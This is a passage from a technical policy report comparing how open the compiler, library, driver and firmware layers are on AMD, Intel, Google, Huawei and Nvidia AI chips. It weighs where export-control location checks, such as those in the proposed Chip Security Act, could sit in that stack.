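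## The same compilers on AMD, Intel, Google and Huawei chips

Triton, XLA and TVM all use LLVM to produce machine code for AMD GPUs, so they don't need a substitute for ptxas, Nvidia's closed assembler. Their need for ptxas on Nvidia chips therefore comes from Nvidia, not from how the compilers work.

### AMD's open route to machine code

LLVM's AMDGPU backend selects and orders the instructions, assigns registers, and encodes the result in a code object, AMD's equivalent of a cubin. AMD also publishes manuals for its instruction sets, so outsiders can check the backend's output or write their own backend.

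Triton takes an AMD kernel through the same stages as an Nvidia one until it reaches LLVM IR, though it chooses different layouts and matrix instructions. LLVM then compiles the IR to AMD's native instructions, whereas for Nvidia it stops at PTX. XLA sends both its Triton fusions and the kernels from its own emitters through LLVM's AMD backend. TVM's route changes more. According to Apache TVM, it generates LLVM IR for AMD instead of the C++ source code it generates for Nvidia, and LLVM compiles that IR to native instructions.

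The multiply-add from the earlier PTX example might look like this on an AMD data-centre chip:

```
global_load_dword   v4, v0, s[0:1]
global_load_dword   v5, v0, s[2:3]
s_waitcnt           vmcnt(0)
v_fmac_f32          v6, v4, v5
global_store_dword  v0, v6, s[4:5]
```

The third line makes the threads wait until both loads have arrived. Unlike Nvidia's chips, AMD's track most arithmetic delays in hardware, so the compiler doesn't have to count those cycles. Some matrix instructions still need extra spacing, but the rules are in LLVM's public source.

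AMD still supplies much of the other software through ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. ROCm includes hipBLASLt for matrix multiplication, MIOpen for convolutions and RCCL for communication between GPUs. XLA calls AMD's libraries much as it calls cuBLAS and cuDNN on Nvidia chips. AMD publishes the source code for these three libraries, the user-space part of its driver and the driver's Linux kernel module.

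SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat* describes AMD's compiler and most of its kernels as open source. The exceptions include some kernels that AMD ships as compiled code objects in AITer, its library for language models. AMD also ships its firmware as binaries.

### Rewriting Triton's machine code

A public assembler lets people edit a kernel after compilation. In *AsmEvo*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to speed up compiled AMD kernels without the source code. Most of the researchers work at AMD.

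AsmEvo first disassembles the code object and recovers details that a disassembler omits, such as branch targets and the kernel's resource declarations. It then reassembles the unchanged kernel and compares it with the original to check that nothing was lost. A profiler finds the instructions where threads wait longest, and the agent edits that part. AsmEvo rebuilds the kernel with the same arguments and memory layout, so the program that launches it needs no changes.

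Without source code, AsmEvo can judge correctness only against the original binary's output. For simple kernels, it works out the arguments from the code object and generates test inputs. It surrounds each array with known values to detect any write outside the array.

Production kernels often receive pointers to complicated data structures, which AsmEvo can't generate. It therefore intercepts a real launch and saves the launch dimensions, the arguments and the GPU memory they point to. It then runs the original and edited kernels from that saved state. For floating-point results, the outputs' cosine similarity must be at least 0.9999, and no number may differ by more than 0.001. Integers must match exactly. AsmEvo repeats the check three times and benchmarks only the kernels that pass.

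This is a test, not a proof like Volta's for PTX, so an edited kernel could still fail on a matrix shape missing from the saved launches.

Liu and colleagues took four Triton kernels from vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving language models, and ran them on an MI300X:

| Kernel | Source | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | vLLM | 1.343 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | vLLM | 1.234 |
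| Matrix multiplication with compressed weights | SGLang | 1.133 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer with small added adapters | SGLang | 1.025 |

They also made four AITer kernels 0.7 to 31 percent faster. The one that computes the backward pass of attention, which is used only in training, gained 4.9 percent.

LLVM's open backend, like ptxas, evidently produces code that could run faster. He and Yoneki could only move instructions up or down in Nvidia's code, while AsmEvo's agent could also add, remove and replace them. This may explain part of AsmEvo's larger gains, though the kernels and chips were different too. Its search takes up to 12 hours on four GPUs per kernel, and on a set of benchmark kernels only about 5 percent of the attempted edits were kept. LLVM's developers could turn some of the successful edits into general improvements to the compiler, but outsiders can't do that with ptxas.

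### Meta's training on AMD GPUs

The best evidence about training comes from *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from Meta and AMD. Meta uses tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs to train recommendation models, which predict what users will click on. The paper compares ten of these models on the MI350X and Nvidia's B200, with the same batch sizes and number of GPUs, from 8 to 128. The AMD chips averaged 101.2 percent of the B200's speed, ranging from 82 to 130 percent.

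Meta could translate most of its CUDA code automatically into HIP, AMD's similar language. AI agents fixed many of the remaining build errors and wrote replacements for small missing libraries. Making the result fast took changes at nearly every level:

| Part | Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hipBLASLt | Too many matrix shapes to tune one by one | A model that predicts good tile sizes | 93% of the speed from exhaustive tuning |
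| RCCL | Half the speed of Nvidia's NCCL | New message formats and routing | Within 10 to 15% of NCCL |
| CUDA kernels | Slow updates when many threads change one number | Threads add up their results in groups first | Up to 4.34 times as fast in one kernel |
| Triton kernels | Settings chosen for Nvidia chips | New settings and a cheaper activation formula | One attention kernel fell from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds |
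| rocSOLVER | Slow matrix decomposition in the optimiser | A better division of the work | Close to the B200 at the sizes Meta uses |

The model for hipBLASLt, called Origami, replaces timing on the chip with a calculation. In simplified form, it estimates

time = rounds × (first load + steps × the slower of arithmetic and memory + final store).

The number of rounds depends on how the tiles fit the chip. For example, 20 tiles on 8 compute units take three rounds, and half the units sit idle in the last one. Origami calculates this for every available tile size within microseconds and picks the lowest total. Triton programmers can also use Origami through the tritonBLAS library.

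The same Triton kernel source ran on both chips, but the settings that made it fastest differed. Nvidia's chips have a hardware unit for copying data, so kernels on them often work well with four to seven pipeline stages. The MI350X has no such unit, and kernels on it ran best with about two.

Sometimes the algorithm had to change too. In one attention kernel, several groups of threads added to the same gradients, which forced the MI350X's eight compute dies to coordinate. The backward pass took twice as long as on a B200. An AI agent rewrote the kernel to add up the gradients in registers, which cut its time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and made it 15 to 20 percent faster than on the B200. Whole-model training sped up by 25 percent.

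The overall comparison used B200s that Meta caps at 750 watts so that it can cool them with air, and AMD MI350Xs that run at 1,000 watts. A standard B200 server allows 1,000 watts per chip, so other companies may find the B200 ahead. But the comparison also used equal batch sizes, which held the AMD chips back because their larger memory can fit bigger batches.

Language models could also fare worse than recommendation models, because they spend more of their time on matrix multiplication. Meta's matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200. In the earlier example of a transformer layer, weight multiplications made up 84 percent of the arithmetic. If they also took 84 percent of the time on the B200, and everything else ran equally fast on both chips, a language model would train on the MI350X at 63 to 80 percent of the B200's speed.

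That estimate is probably too low. Part of the gap came from irregular matrix shapes, and part from TF32, a reduced-precision form of 32-bit arithmetic that the MI350X has to emulate with three bf16 multiplications. Language-model training normally uses more regular shapes and bf16 or smaller formats. In MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry benchmark, AMD reports that its MI355X came within 5 percent of the B200 when fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and within 6 percent when pre-training Llama 3.1 8B. Both companies' chips used 4-bit formats, and the MI355X is liquid-cooled and can draw 1,400 watts.

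Zhang and colleagues also report that Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but they leave the performance analysis for later work. New models can require changes to the training program too. AMD found that several features of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, broke assumptions in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training library.

Meta's training runs still depend on AMD's libraries, runtime and firmware, which AMD's engineers helped to improve. But the two companies could rewrite the internals of the matrix multiplication library and contribute the changes to the public version. A customer with the same complaint about cuBLAS would have to wait for Nvidia to fix it.

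### Anthropic's three-day port

The three-day port to the MI355X that Downing reported is weaker evidence about training. Anthropic described it in a presentation to investors before its stock market listing. According to Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview needed little human help to reach usable performance, and a footnote limits the result to prompt processing for one Anthropic model.

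Prompt processing runs a model's forward pass over many tokens at once, so it uses large matrix multiplications and attention, like the forward pass in training. But it needs no gradients, optimiser or exchange of gradients between GPUs, and Meta had to do much of its work on those parts. The three days and the usual 6 to 12 months may also cover different tasks. Sina describes the longer figure as the time dozens of engineers need to adopt a new chip platform, which probably involves more than prompt processing for one model.

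Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had described similar work at an AMD event in July 2026. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* reports that one engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude and told it to get the machine running. SemiAnalysis argues that AMD's open code gives it an advantage when AI agents do the engineering. This is plausible because an agent can read and fix the source code of a failing library. Nvidia's software is closed, so Stapleton's agents had to work out some instructions by experiment.

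Both companies have a financial interest in this story. Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next GPUs, and Fierce Network reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The order is still a sign that Anthropic expects the software to work at scale. AMD says the new systems are for training and inference, and that Anthropic already uses the MI355X.

### Intel's graphics compiler

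Spoczynski and colleagues explain that Triton's compiler produces SPIR-V for Intel GPUs, which the Intel Graphics Compiler then turns into machine code. SPIR-V has much the same role as PTX has on Nvidia chips, but Intel publishes the source of its graphics compiler, so a developer who finds a bug in this last stage can fix it and rebuild the compiler.

TVM can target Intel GPUs through OpenCL or Vulkan. With Vulkan on Linux, Mesa provides a second open compiler, independent of Intel's. Intel added XLA support through a plug-in. It publishes the source code of its main neural network library, oneDNN, and its communication library, oneCCL. Its broader math library, oneMKL, is closed.

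Triton's open code hasn't by itself made it fast on Intel chips. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel built Xe-Forge, a system that uses a language model to adapt existing Triton kernels to Intel's hardware. They gave the model a list of the hardware's constraints because its training data lacked them. On an Arc Pro B70 workstation card, Xe-Forge made attention kernels 2 to 13.3 times as fast, so the originals must have suited the chip badly. The researchers also cite ML-Triton, a version of the Triton compiler with extra stages, which reached over 95 percent of the speed of expert-written kernels on Intel GPUs. These results cover individual kernels, and there is little public evidence of large language models trained on Intel GPUs.

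### Google's TPUs

XLA's open-source code stops at an earlier stage of compilation for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, than for Nvidia's GPUs. JAX passes the program as StableHLO to libtpu, a library that Google distributes only as a binary. libtpu contains a version of XLA with the TPU-specific stages, and the runtime that loads programs and controls the chip.

The public XLA code includes many of the general graph optimisations and PJRT, the interface through which JAX calls libtpu. It doesn't include the code that selects TPU instructions, assigns memory on the chip and schedules the work. Google also doesn't publish an instruction set like PTX at which another compiler could take over.

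Programmers can write their own TPU kernels in JAX's Pallas language, choosing tile sizes and when to copy data. Pallas and the first part of its TPU compiler, Mosaic, are open source, but libtpu still does the final compilation. TVM's list of targets doesn't include the TPU, and Triton's main project doesn't support it either.

XLA therefore depends more on the chip's maker when it compiles for a TPU than for an Nvidia GPU. On an Nvidia GPU, users can read how XLA and Triton divide up a matrix multiplication and can change the PTX that the compilers generate. TPU users can inspect the graph and the source of any Pallas kernel, but can't change the compiler below that.

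### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei maintains an open-source version of Triton for its Ascend AI chips. The chips have separate units for matrix and vector arithmetic, and software has to move data between the units' memories, so Triton's usual GPU compilation stages don't suit them well. Huawei's version converts Triton IR to AscendNPU IR, an open-source set of MLIR-based representations. Huawei's BiSheng compiler then produces the machine code.

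TVM's main project has no Ascend target, but two tools that use TVM can generate code for Ascend chips. Huawei built TBE, an older tool for writing Ascend kernels, on top of TVM. TileLang, an open kernel language, can generate code in Ascend C, Huawei's version of C++. Code from both tools goes through Huawei's compiler. XLA's main project does not appear to have an Ascend backend.

In September 2025 Huawei promised to open most of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, by the end of that year. It promised only open interfaces for the compiler and its virtual instruction set. Under that plan, outsiders could generate input for the compiler and study many of Huawei's kernels, but they couldn't rebuild the last stage of compilation. Ascend would have a closed assembler, like Nvidia, but more open math libraries.

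The table below shows whether each layer's source code is public. "Partly open" means the maker publishes some important components and keeps others closed.

| Chip maker | Compiler that writes machine code | Math libraries | Communication between chips | Driver and runtime | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Closed (ptxas) | Partly open (CUTLASS templates open, cuBLAS and cuDNN closed) | Open (NCCL) | Partly open (operating-system module open, libcuda closed) | Closed |
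| AMD | Open (LLVM) | Partly open (hipBLASLt and MIOpen open, some AITer kernels closed) | Open (RCCL) | Open | Closed |
| Intel | Open (Intel Graphics Compiler) | Partly open (oneDNN open, oneMKL closed) | Open (oneCCL) | Open | Closed |
| Google | Closed (libtpu) | Closed (built into libtpu) | Closed (libtpu) | Closed (libtpu) | Closed |
| Huawei | Closed (BiSheng) | Partly open (CANN) | Partly open (CANN) | Partly open (CANN) | Closed |

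## Which layers would still have to be replaced to train without vendor checks

Training a model on Nvidia GPUs without any Nvidia component that could carry a governance check would require replacing much more than the compilers. Outsiders have built substitutes for every software layer above the firmware, but no one appears to have combined them to train a large model, and several would not work on a large cluster. Nobody outside Nvidia can replace the firmware on recent chips, because those chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

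### The Nvidia stack, layer by layer

The table applies the three meanings of independence to each layer: whether its source is open, whether a working substitute exists, and whether the chip will accept one. The two middle columns cover training, or inference where only inference has been demonstrated.

| Layer | Open source? | Substitute on one machine? | Substitute on a large cluster? | Will the chip accept it? |
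|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel compiler (Triton, XLA, TVM) | Yes | Already independent | Already independent | Yes |
| Assembler (ptxas) | No | Partly, for inference on some chips | No | Yes |
| Math libraries (cuBLAS, cuDNN) | No | Yes, usually with some loss of speed | Mostly | Yes |
| Communication library (NCCL) | Yes, but it needs CUDA | Not needed with one GPU | No | Yes |
| User-space driver (libcuda) | No | Partly, for inference | No | Yes |
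| Operating-system module | Yes | Partly, through Nouveau | No | Yes |
| GSP firmware | No | No | No | No |
| Silicon | No | Only by buying another maker's chip | Only by buying another maker's chips | Not applicable |

The assembler and the user-space driver are the largest gaps above the firmware. CUDA++ replaced both on a DGX Spark, but only for inference. Replacing libcuda for training is a bigger job because PyTorch, JAX and NCCL all call CUDA functions. A developer would have to reproduce the functions these programs use or change the programs. NCCL's source is public, so a developer could adapt it to a new driver instead of rewriting it from scratch.

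In a cluster, Nvidia's NVLink switches and InfiniBand network cards also run their own Nvidia firmware, so a company that replaced all the software on its GPUs could still depend on Nvidia for the connections between them. It could buy network cards from another maker, but NVLink switches have no direct substitute.

Rare errors matter more on a cluster too. Suppose each GPU launches 1,000 kernels per second and a fault in a substitute driver corrupts one launch in a billion. A single GPU would hit the fault about once every 12 days. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would hit it about every 100 seconds, and one bad result can spread to every other GPU when they exchange gradients. A driver that works well on a desktop could therefore be far from ready for a large training run.

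Nobody has measured how much speed such a run would lose. The earlier estimates put training without cuBLAS and cuDNN at 76 to 96 percent of normal speed. In one small benchmark, the open NVK driver and its compiler reached 70 to 92 percent of the speed of Nvidia's Vulkan driver. If the two losses multiplied, training would run at 53 to 88 percent of normal speed, and a 30-day run would take 34 to 56 days. This is only an illustration, because the second range comes from graphics cards and no open compiler yet generates fast code for the Tensor Cores of an H100 or B200.

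### Why firmware is different

A substitute for ptxas is hard to write, but the chip will run its output if the instructions are valid. Firmware also has to pass the signature check described earlier.

To sign a release, Nvidia first computes the firmware's hash, or digital fingerprint. It then combines the hash with a secret number, its private key, to produce the signature. The chip uses a matching public key to turn the signature back into a hash, and compares this with the hash of the firmware it has received. A miniature version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Here "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33, the public key is 3 and the private key is 7:

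```
Nvidia's firmware has the hash 5
Nvidia signs it:            5^7  mod 33 = 14
The chip checks it:         14^3 mod 33 = 5     match, so the chip runs it

Altered firmware has the hash 6
The chip checks it:         14^3 mod 33 = 5     no match, so the chip stops
```

Whoever made the altered version would need the private key to sign it. Anyone could work out that key from the public key with numbers this small, but real keys have hundreds of digits to make that infeasible. A chip's maker usually stores a hash of the genuine public key in memory that nobody can change after manufacture, so that the chip can recognise the key.

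Better compiler engineers or more capable AI agents therefore don't help with firmware in the way they do with ptxas, because an H100 would reject even excellent firmware that Nvidia hadn't signed. Only Nvidia could change this, by signing other people's firmware or letting owners add their own keys. Most personal computers already let owners add keys for the software that starts the machine, but Nvidia does not appear to offer this for its data-centre GPUs.

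Signing firmware has an ordinary security purpose. Cloud companies rent the same GPU to one customer after another, and without signatures a malicious customer might leave altered firmware behind. An owner can use the signature to check who approved the code, but not what the code does.

In principle, Nvidia could write GSP firmware that prevented a chip from starting or slowed it down under certain conditions. Such a check would affect Triton, cuBLAS and CUDA++ kernels, since all of them need a GPU that the firmware has started. Replacing the compiler would not remove this check or one built into the silicon. Even Nvidia could not remove a silicon check from a chip it had already sold unless it had designed a way to turn the check off.

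There is no public evidence that Nvidia's current firmware restricts chips in this way, though at least one government has alleged something similar. In 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about its H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the firmware is closed.

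### Where current proposals put the check

Most current proposals are about where a chip is, not what it computes. The leading technical method is a ping. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip answers with an authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond:

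maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can delay the reply of a chip that is where it should be.

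This check depends on a key in the silicon and on the firmware or secure software that uses it, not on how the chip's kernels were compiled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. Research cited by Transformer suggests that the update might cost less than a million dollars. That figure excludes the cost of running the servers and following up suspicious results.

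Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the chip's keys may also be vulnerable to someone with physical access to it. They propose identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, compared several tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The researchers preferred a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. They expected it to help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warned of significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. They recommended that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

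Some think-tank proposals go beyond checking a chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a possible later stage in which regulators could remotely lock chips in restricted places or throttle some of their capabilities. That would need new on-chip mechanisms, which no US law requires.

#### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By July, the Senate's managers planned to include it in the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval its supporters needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress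 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote the next day that congressional leaders could release the full defence bill within days. As of 5 December 2026 the act is not law, and its final wording could still change.

The most detailed recent wording is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a Republican congressman from Michigan offered in June. In this version, the security mechanism on an exported chip would have to let the Commerce Department find out whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip. It could be:

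- an on-site audit or inventory;
- a regular statement from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips;
- a ping to a trusted server, through secure software or firmware;
- another method that Commerce finds reliable.

Several limits in this text affect which layer would hold a check. The act would not direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, so the first technical checks would most likely run in firmware or software on existing designs. Nor would it direct Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this clause explicitly forbids such mechanisms. The wording is somewhat weaker, since it stops anyone from reading the act as an order to require them but does not ban them.

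The act's requirements would not apply to chips in the United States or to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The DGX Spark, the Jetson boards and consumer graphics cards would therefore probably be exempt. Open compilers and drivers also work best on these Nvidia products. Nobody has a complete substitute for Nvidia's software on the H100 and B200, which the act would cover when companies export them.

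Commerce would have a year from enactment to introduce the first requirement. If the act became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a mechanism until December 2027. Commerce would then have until late 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and, in the slowest case, until about the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman argues that these deadlines are far too long and notes that an earlier version gave Commerce only 180 days for the first step. Rehman adds that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner might have time to prepare.

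The text became weaker in at least one other way between March and June. The version Rehman quotes would make Commerce require reports when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location or there was evidence of tampering. Under Huizenga's version, Commerce "may" include that requirement in its rule.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects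 more broadly that the bill doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

#### Nvidia's own software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, the location-monitoring program. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The program covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia sells each year, and the announcement didn't extend the requirement to other customers.

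Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had followed the export rules.

| Proposal | Layer | Effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote locking or throttling | Probably firmware and silicon | Restricts the chip | Think-tank idea, which no US law requires |
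| Ping-based location check | A key in the chip, used by firmware or secure software | Reports a possible diversion | One option in the Chip Security Act, not yet law |
| Fleet Intelligence | Software that the customer installs | Reports identity and location | In use, with a requirement announced for neoclouds outside the US |
| Check in a compiler or math library | ptxas, cuBLAS or similar | None specified | No public proposal found |

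The last row is the most relevant to Triton, XLA and TVM. Neither the bill nor the think-tank reports propose a check in ptxas, cuBLAS or another part of the compilation path. The bill's definition includes "software-enabled" mechanisms, so it doesn't exclude such a check. But Commerce would need the mechanism to show that nobody had diverted the chip, and a compiler would struggle to do that because it may run on a different computer, in a different country, from the GPU that later runs the code it produces.

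### Would a check in Nvidia's compiler or libraries work?

The first argument for such a check is that many people depend on this software. All three compilers normally rely on Nvidia's tools to produce code for its chips, and most large training runs on those chips call cuBLAS or cuDNN. New chips also need new versions of the tools, as the DGX Spark failures showed. If Nvidia built a check into the tools for its next generation of chips, most early buyers would have no alternative. Nvidia could also add the check without redesigning the chip.

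A control can be useful even if a determined expert could avoid it. AI Frontiers argues this about location checks, which could give authorities an early sign of suspicious activity even if they aren't fully secure. A company training a large model has a lot to lose from slower kernels and less reliable software. If leaving Nvidia's tools stretched a 30-day run to between 34 and 56 days, many companies would keep using them.

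One problem with this argument is that a compiler has access to little information about a training run. The table below shows what information each layer normally handles.

| Layer | Information available | Important information missing |
|---|---|---|
| ptxas | The instructions in one kernel | How often, where and on how many GPUs the kernel will run |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | The operation and the matrix sizes in each call | Kernels from other sources |
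| NCCL | The number of GPUs and the data they exchange | What the GPUs are computing |
| libcuda | The kernels that a program loads and launches | The purpose of the work |
| Firmware | The chip's identity, state and power use | The structure of the model |

A matrix multiplication kernel for a language model may also be useful for chemistry or weather forecasting. The backward pass of attention is a clearer sign of training, but fine-tuning a small model on one GPU requires it just as training a large model on 10,000 does. Programs launch every kernel through libcuda, so it is a better place than ptxas to measure the scale of a run, but it is one of the layers that CUDA++ replaced.

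The closest precedent is a limit on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021 Nvidia released a consumer card, the RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed, to keep more cards available for gamers. Nvidia said the limit relied on a handshake between the driver, the firmware and the chip, not just the driver. Less than a month later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit in some cases.

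This suggests that even Nvidia did not want to rely on software alone, and that a vendor can weaken its own check by mistake. Mining was also easier to target than training because it repeats one well-known calculation, whereas training shares many kernels with inference.

The strongest argument against putting a check in vendor software is that the check lasts only until someone has a good enough substitute. CUDA++ suggests that AI agents are making substitutes cheaper to write. Because ptxas is free and fast, few companies have had a reason to pay for a replacement. If Nvidia restricted it with a check, the affected companies would have a strong reason to fund one, and a single open-source release could then serve all of them.

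Having to support each new GPU generation, which delayed NAK's developers, slows this process but doesn't stop it. A company that wants to use every new generation would have to repeat the work every year or two, while an organisation with a fixed stock of H100s would only have to do it once. Any organisation that could train a large model already has the GPUs, so it wouldn't have to buy test hardware.

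A company competing in an open market might find a 20 percent slowdown unacceptable, but an organisation that could not legally buy the chips might accept half speed because its alternative is having no system. A check in a compiler could therefore be most effective against companies with little intention of breaking the rules.

The effect of removing a check depends on whether it restricts the chip or only reports on it. If a compiler refused to build certain kernels, it would not restrict anyone who used another compiler. If a GPU stopped responding to location checks, its owner could keep training, but the authorities would have a reason to ask where it was. A location-check program may therefore be useful even if owners can remove it, provided that someone has a list of the chips and investigates those that don't respond. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep such a record, and Rehman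 argues that the record should be compulsory.

A location check also leaves a large gap unrelated to compilers, because a chip in an approved data centre passes no matter who rents it. The Commerce Department's new remote-access rules address this separately, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

### Reasons to want an open stack

Most people who want to replace Nvidia's tools have reasons other than avoiding a check. Spark owners wanted their new computers to work. Modular's users had older GPUs and drivers, and Mesa's developers want Linux to run well on Nvidia cards. Meta's work with AMD shows how much a large customer can improve when it has the source. Open compilers also let researchers reproduce each other's results and look for errors that a proof about PTX would miss.

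Trust is another reason. A hospital, a bank or a foreign government may want to inspect the software that handles its data, and China's accusation against Nvidia shows that such concerns are hard to answer when the code is closed. Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, and CAIS Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act would let them use on-site audits instead of pings.

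A government that treated work on open compilers as suspicious would therefore burden many legitimate users and gain little control over where GPUs are located. The ping in the current proposals works the same way whether ptxas or an open assembler produced the kernel the GPU is running. Restricting Triton, NAK or similar projects would only make sense as part of a check inside the compilation path, and nobody appears to have proposed such a check.

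Buying another maker's chip replaces the silicon and firmware too, but the new chip usually has closed firmware of its own. The Chip Security Act would also cover exports of AMD's data-centre GPUs. A buyer could avoid a US requirement by using a chip from a company outside US control, such as Huawei, but would then depend on that company's compiler and firmware. Huizenga's text allows for this kind of competition by making Commerce assess foreign chips every year and letting it waive the requirements if they burden American companies too much.
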